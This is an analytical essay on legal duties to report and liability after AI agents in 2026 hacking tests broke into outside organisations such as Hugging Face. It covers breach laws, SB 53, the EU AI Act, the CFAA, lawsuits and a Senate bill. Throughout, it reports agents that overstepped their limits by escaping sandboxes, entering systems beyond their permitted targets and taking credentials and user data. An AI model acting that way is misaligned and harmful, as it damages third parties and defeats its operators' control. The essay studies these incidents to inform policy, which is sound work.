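Aviation already protects people who report safety problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, that gives them limited immunity. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, endorses a proposal to apply two aviation principles to AI reporting: separating reports from liability and having independent bodies investigate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for companies that disclose near misses.

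Confidentiality matters because a useful report on an agent reveals a lot about its operator. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what such a report might need, including the agent's memory, tools and degree of autonomy. The experts also worried about leaks and about attacks on the reporting system. The paper cites EU aviation rules that remove identifying details from reports.

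The protection has to be limited to those who report. If a general amnesty halved both D and P, the threshold would still be 25 per cent. Aviation also differs from these incidents because a pilot shares the danger of a faulty aircraft, while an operator doesn't lose its own passwords when its agent steals someone else's. *The California Report* says reporting systems may work better where reporters have a shared interest in reporting, or receive safe harbours or other incentives. An affected organisation also can't learn from an anonymised report that it needs to change its passwords, so operators should receive protection only if they have notified the organisation as well.

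Laboratories might be more willing to share incidents confidentially, with one another or with a trusted third party, than to disclose them publicly. For example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for a report in May 2026. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes.

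*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of Indian telecoms, proposes giving companies access to anonymised industry findings as an incentive to report, so that they have a reason to contribute as well as to learn from others' reports. Sharing raises q somewhat, because more people know about the incident. The main weakness of sharing is that several laboratories could learn about an intrusion while the affected organisation still does not know.

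Whistleblower protection raises q without changing D or P, but only if enough people know about the intrusion. If the operator in the table let only three employees learn of it, q would fall from 40 to about 14 per cent, even with the protection. At Uber, a group of employees knew about the breach, and it still stayed secret for a year.

A penalty for delay raises P, but it can also deter an operator that has already missed the deadline from disclosing. Suppose an operator that discloses late must pay a fine of 15 on top of D. With P at 60, disclosure would cost it 25 and silence about 13 on average, so it would stay silent. The fine for reporting late therefore has to be much smaller than the penalty for never reporting.

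Clear reporting rules may also discourage managers from trading shares on undisclosed cyberattacks. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers tended to make such trades where disclosure was more a matter of discretion, and were less likely to where state law clearly required them to report the attacks. A manager can therefore profit from a delay that harms the company's investors.

None of the four remedies gives an operator much reason to search its logs, and a deadline that starts when the operator discovers an intrusion may give it a reason not to. Regulators could instead require regular searches, or let outside investigators choose which transcripts to examine. METR's proposal for systematic incident logs would help, as long as someone other than the operator can check whether the logs are complete.

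## Legal duties to report and liability for damage

Most breach laws place the duty to report on whoever holds the data. In the accidental intrusions of 2026, the data holder had usually not noticed the intrusion. For example, The Indian Express reported that none of the affected Indian organisations had detected the access. These laws do not clearly cover the operators, which did eventually know.

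Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate hearing on September 30 that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks their most advanced models or a hostile group uses them (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Under most of the legal texts, an operator whose own agent breaks into another organisation is also largely free of any duty to report it, though a few could apply.

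### Rules for whoever holds the data

Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to report a breach. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, has to tell the controller. An outside party whose agent copied the data is neither, so Article 33 does not require it to report. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental access and does not require financial loss.

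| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers of personal data | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Essential and important organisations in listed sectors | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
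| US securities rule | Listed companies | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material |
| CERT-In's directions of 2022 | Service providers, companies and public bodies | CERT-In | Six hours after noticing an incident or hearing of it |
| US critical-infrastructure law of 2022 | Organisations that its final rule will define | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred |

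NIS2 requires organisations to report incidents that significantly affect their own services. An operator may therefore not have to report its agent's intrusion into another organisation's database if the operator's own services keep running normally, even though NIS2 counts an incident as significant when it could cause considerable damage to other people or organisations.

The US securities rule likewise covers unauthorised events "conducted through" a company's information systems only if they endanger that company's own systems or information. Listed companies such as Meta and Google would therefore not have to file under this rule merely because one of their models had entered another business's systems.

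The critical-infrastructure law does not require anyone to report incidents until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. The rule appears not to have been in force during the July intrusions, and the proposal in any case dealt with incidents at the reporting organisation.

India's directions come closest to covering the operator. Their list of reportable incidents includes unauthorised access to computer systems and data, and they don't limit the duty to incidents on the reporter's own systems. CERT-In's guidance extends the directions to foreign companies that serve Indian users. On a literal reading, an AI developer that discovers its agent has accessed an Indian company's records without authorisation has six hours to report it. But CERT-In described the developers' reports in October as voluntary, which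 suggests that it doesn't read the directions this way.

An operator can also have duties because its agent brought data back. If the agent's transcripts contain another organisation's customer records, the operator is storing personal data and may be the controller of that copy. It might then have to tell those customers that it has their data. It is doubtful that the operator must also report the original break-in under Article 33, because it was the other organisation's security that failed.

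### AI laws and the threshold of harm

Laws on advanced AI do bind the developer, which in the laboratory cases was also the operator, but they mostly apply only to harm far greater than these intrusions caused.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general models, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the 15-day duty applies only to large developers, but the statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack applies it to any frontier developer.

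According to an analysis by the California Assembly, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

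The events of 2026 did too little harm to meet the definition of catastrophic risk in California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), though they otherwise fit it rather well. The definition includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Even an agent that did $900,000 of damage to each of a thousand companies would fall short of the financial threshold.

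One category requires no injury or loss. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count. An ordinary break-in with a password from a public file would not qualify either.

SB 53 also requires large developers to summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These assessments could cover an unreleased research model like the one at OpenAI. But the summaries are confidential and address future risk, so they wouldn't warn anyone whose password an agent had taken.

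New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it covers none of these events. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires reports to contain the same information as California's, and the Act's definition of an incident is also largely the same. New York will therefore receive reports of much the same events sooner than California. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and it gives injured parties no right to sue, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

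The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident can involve death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can also be a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which include the protection of personal data. An agent that reads private records might therefore cause a serious incident even if nobody is hurt.

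The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act is more specific. A company that has signed the code should file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta declined. The Act leaves open whether these duties apply to a model that the developer never placed on the EU market, and the code can't settle that question.

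### The rules applied to two intrusions

Hugging Face was the first to discover the attack on it, but the real business that Claude Opus 4.7 entered, which shared a name with the model's fictional target, apparently learned of the intrusion from Anthropic.

| Duty | Hugging Face | The business that Opus 4.7 entered |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR report by the affected organisation | Arises if the search records contained personal data and people were at risk | Arises if the GDPR covers the business and people were at risk |
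| GDPR report by the operator | Disputed | Disputed |
| US securities filing | None, as neither company was listed in July | None for Anthropic |
| SB 53 report | None under the injury categories, disputed under the deception category | None on the published facts |
| RAISE Act report | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| Report under the EU code | Disputed | Disputed |

If the operational records that the agents read contained personal data, Hugging Face probably knew enough for the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to be running when it shut the agents out on July 13. Only some search queries can identify a person.

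If the attack was reportable under SB 53, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it, counting from July 20, when it found evidence of its role. No one is known to have been hurt, so a duty to report would depend on the law's deception category. OpenAI could argue that an attack aimed at benchmark material did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe on the scale the law describes. California could argue that hundreds of agents acting together for days did materially raise that risk. No court has interpreted the provision.

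Under the EU code, OpenAI's five days to report the attack would have ended on July 25. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was on sale, but the internal research model that carried out most of it was not. OpenAI could therefore argue that the code didn't cover part of the attack. Reports go to the AI Office and not to the public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

In the Anthropic case, the agents took every user's email address, which is personal data under the GDPR. California's breach law requires a business to notify the owner of a stolen email address only if it was taken together with a password or security answer that opens an account. The same theft could therefore require the business to report under the GDPR but not under California law.

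If Anthropic first reached the business on July 27, the GDPR deadline would have fallen on July 30, the day Anthropic told the public. The business would have had three days to examine an intrusion that Anthropic had already studied. If the EU code applied, Anthropic's own five-day deadline would have fallen on July 29.

None of these texts clearly obliged the operator to tell the affected organisation in either case. A report to a regulator might have led to a warning, but only if the regulator had passed the information on.

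### Intent in American and British hacking law

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Recklessly damaging the computer through such access is a separate offence.

Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a prosecutor could rely on the word "recklessly". The argument would be that OpenAI consciously disregarded a known risk when it ran a capable model on hacking tasks with the safeguards off and an internet connection. But recklessness in this offence concerns only the damage. The access must still be intentional, and an operator that believed its agents were attacking targets in a sealed exercise did not intend them to enter Hugging Face.

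Under the Justice Department's charging policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has much the same structure. Section 1 covers anyone who makes a computer do something with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised. They need not intend to access any particular computer, so the section covers an attacker who lets an agent choose its victims. Section 3 covers acts that impair a computer. The person need only be reckless about the impairment, but must know that the act is unauthorised.

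Both laws are fairly easy to apply to a deliberate attack. The person behind the PaperCut campaign wanted agents to enter other people's servers, and it doesn't matter that the agents issued the commands.

### The Morris worm

Lawyers who favour prosecution often cite *United States v. Morris*, which an appeals court decided in 1991. In November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, had released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He wanted to show how weak security was, and designed the worm to spread quietly and use little computing time.

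The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris expected administrators to block it by making their computers falsely report that they did, so he programmed the worm to install itself anyway one time in seven. These checks happened far more often than he had estimated. Copies accumulated, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding.

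Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he had intended the damage. The court held that they had to prove only that he had intended the unauthorised access. It upheld his conviction and left in place his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Under the Morris precedent, someone who releases a program can't escape liability by arguing that it did more harm than expected or that nobody was directing it at the time. But Morris built the worm to enter computers that he knew he had no permission to enter. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their agents targets that the agents were allowed to attack, so the intention to enter without permission is missing from their cases, and the precedent doesn't supply it.

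Mondaq also relies on *Bowen v. Porsche*, in which a court in 2021 allowed a claim over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. That case has the same limit, because Porsche meant to send the update to those cars.

*Morris* would fit better if an operator discovered that its agent was inside another organisation's system and let the agent continue, because the operator would then know the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff let a run continue on June 27 after learning that agents were misusing the package server, but there is no published evidence that they knew of the intrusion at Hugging Face before July 20.

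### Whether to prosecute an operator

Ohm made the case for prosecution at the Senate hearing, saying that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". A US company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, and it seems odd that it should escape criminal liability by giving the same work to software.

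However, Ohm's comparison of an AI agent to an employee assumes that the agent can have an intention, which is disputed. If an employee breaks into another company, the law can attribute the employee's intention to the employer, but no court has attributed an intention to an AI agent. Ohm seems to accept this, since 葉 reports that he also called agents' conduct hard to prosecute under current law where no human intended a crime. His comparison supports changing the law better than it supports bringing a charge now.

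Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that intent becomes less of a problem with each incident. Only the first company could say it didn't know its agents could intrude on other systems. He told Johnson that after several public cases, a further intrusion is at least "knowing".

An operator's criminal liability for an agent's intrusion depends on what the law requires the operator to know. Suppose each run has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to an intrusion, independently of the others. An operator starting one run can reasonably expect no intrusion, but an operator starting 100,000 runs has a more than 99 per cent chance of at least one. US criminal law often treats a person as knowing a result that is practically certain to follow, but courts have been reluctant to apply this to harm that is predictable only across a large number of acts. The operator also would not know which computer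 the agent would enter, or when.

Prosecutors could charge individual executives, to whom a fine on the company may mean little. But prosecution could also weaken the incentive to disclose, by punishing companies that searched their records and published what they found while sparing those that never looked. Bailey also objected to rewriting the statute for AI, on the grounds that hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

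On the public evidence, the accidents of 2026 look like weak criminal cases, because the CFAA doesn't make carelessness about access a crime. An operator that connected the same kind of test to the internet today without checking would be much more blameworthy, but its conduct would still look more like gross carelessness than intentional access.

In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but it can't remove the CFAA's requirement of intent.

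### Claims for damage

The CFAA also lets an organisation sue over a violation that has caused it loss. The loss must usually reach $5,000 in a year, which the cost of an investigation would quickly exceed. Mondaq suggests that affected organisations could sue on theories of recklessness or foreseeability. But they would have to prove a violation, so they would face the same problem of intent. The statute also rules out claims for negligent software design.

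A negligence claim doesn't require proof of intent, but the claimant has to show that the operator owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the claimant's loss. The evidence of carelessness is fairly strong in both cases. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after discovering that someone had taken over the package server. Anthropic and its contractor, Irregular, ran hacking exercises for months without checking whether the machines were online.

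It may be harder to prove a loss that negligence law compensates, because US courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses that don't stem from injury or property damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused such damages to local businesses that had lost income after a huge gas leak. A court might treat Hugging Face's main cost, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials, as either property damage or a purely financial loss.

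The operator could also blame the affected organisation. In a state that divides damages by fault, a business that lost $1 million would recover $800,000 if a court found it 20 per cent responsible for the loss because it had published its own password.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (provision quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Claimants must still prove the rest of their claim, including knowledge if they allege a knowing act, and defendants can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable.

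### The two California lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, was the first to test that provision. On September 29 it sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly caused its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. LASST claims that OpenAI's staff acted with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Willful blindness generally means believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation, so misreading an alarm, as OpenAI's staff may have done in June, would not be enough.

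LASST doesn't own the computers that the agents entered, and California's computer crime law lets owners and lessees sue if they suffered a loss. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims based on violations of other laws. Private claimants under that law must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert work and resources to the incident, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case brought by a doctors' association. LASST is asking for an injunction against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

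California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on November 16. His office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its testing. That claim doesn't depend on what the agents intended or whether OpenAI intended a break-in.

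Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted eighty incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, each would owe about $44 million. For a company of OpenAI's size, an injunction restricting how it tests models could matter more than either sum.

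The second claim, public nuisance, concerns harm to a community rather than to one victim. A California appeals court accepted this theory against makers of lead paint in 2017, but the paint was already in people's homes. Here the state has to persuade a court that the risk of future intrusions is a comparable harm and outweighs the social value of the tests.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defence because other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed. Neither lawsuit comes from an organisation that an agent entered, so neither will decide what such an organisation could recover.

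### What contracts can settle

A laboratory's contract with a testing contractor can specify who checks that the network is closed, who must report a fault and how quickly, and who pays if a third party sues. It can include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses. If the contractor has promised an indemnity of up to $500,000 and an affected organisation wins $2 million from the laboratory, the contractor reimburses $500,000 and the laboratory bears the remaining $1.5 million.

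The affected organisation did not sign these terms, so the indemnity can't reduce its claim. It could sue the laboratory, the contractor or both. Anthropic and Irregular each believed the other had closed the connection, and a court would have to decide how much each was at fault. The terms between the two companies are not public.

Hosts' terms of service usually make customers responsible for the code they run and limit the host's liability. Such terms would probably favour Modal in a dispute with the customer whose application became a relay, but they would not bind Hugging Face in a claim over attacks launched from that relay. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so it may have broken a contract as well as any duty of care.

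Contracts can also fill part of the gap in the reporting laws. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask whether their agreements with model providers, testing firms and sandbox platforms require notice of incidents that spread to them from a supplier's environment. Such terms help customers, but a bystander such as the business that Opus 4.7 entered has no agreement to invoke, so the laboratory would have to make its contractor promise to notify outsiders too.

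Mondaq recommends that companies record every decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved the decision, because the record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. The record would also show that the company knew of the risk, so it helps only if the precautions were adequate and staff took them.

### Regulators and the Senate

A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand details of the attack. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one OpenAI had "released", although it was an internal research model that was never public.

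The FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). About two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

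The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Businesses whose systems were entered by a stray agent could hardly have avoided the operator's choices, though some could have closed the opening the agent used. The FTC would also have to show that the injury was substantial. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

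The FTC's investigation may affect disclosure sooner. Uber's former security chief was convicted of obstructing the FTC by hiding a breach while the agency was investigating the company. An operator that deliberately conceals an intrusion covered by the FTC's demands could face a similar charge, even if no breach law required it to report the intrusion.

The Senate hearing on September 30 covered liability and reporting. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, wants AI developers to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked the government and the companies to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. According to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency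 After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026), several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

In early October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

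The developer's offence would remove most of the difficulty of proving intent. OpenAI and Anthropic plainly knew that their models could hack, because the tests were meant to measure that ability, so a case would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. "Reason to know" is a low standard for a crime that could send executives to prison. The offence could also apply to a developer if a criminal later used its downloadable model, depending on what precautions a court thought reasonable for a model that the developer can't recall. The new offences could not apply to the intrusions of 2026, because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

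As MeriTalk describes it, the bill covers liability and contains no duty to report. An operator that discovered its agent in another organisation's database would face a greater risk of being held liable in court, but would still have no federal duty to notify that organisation.
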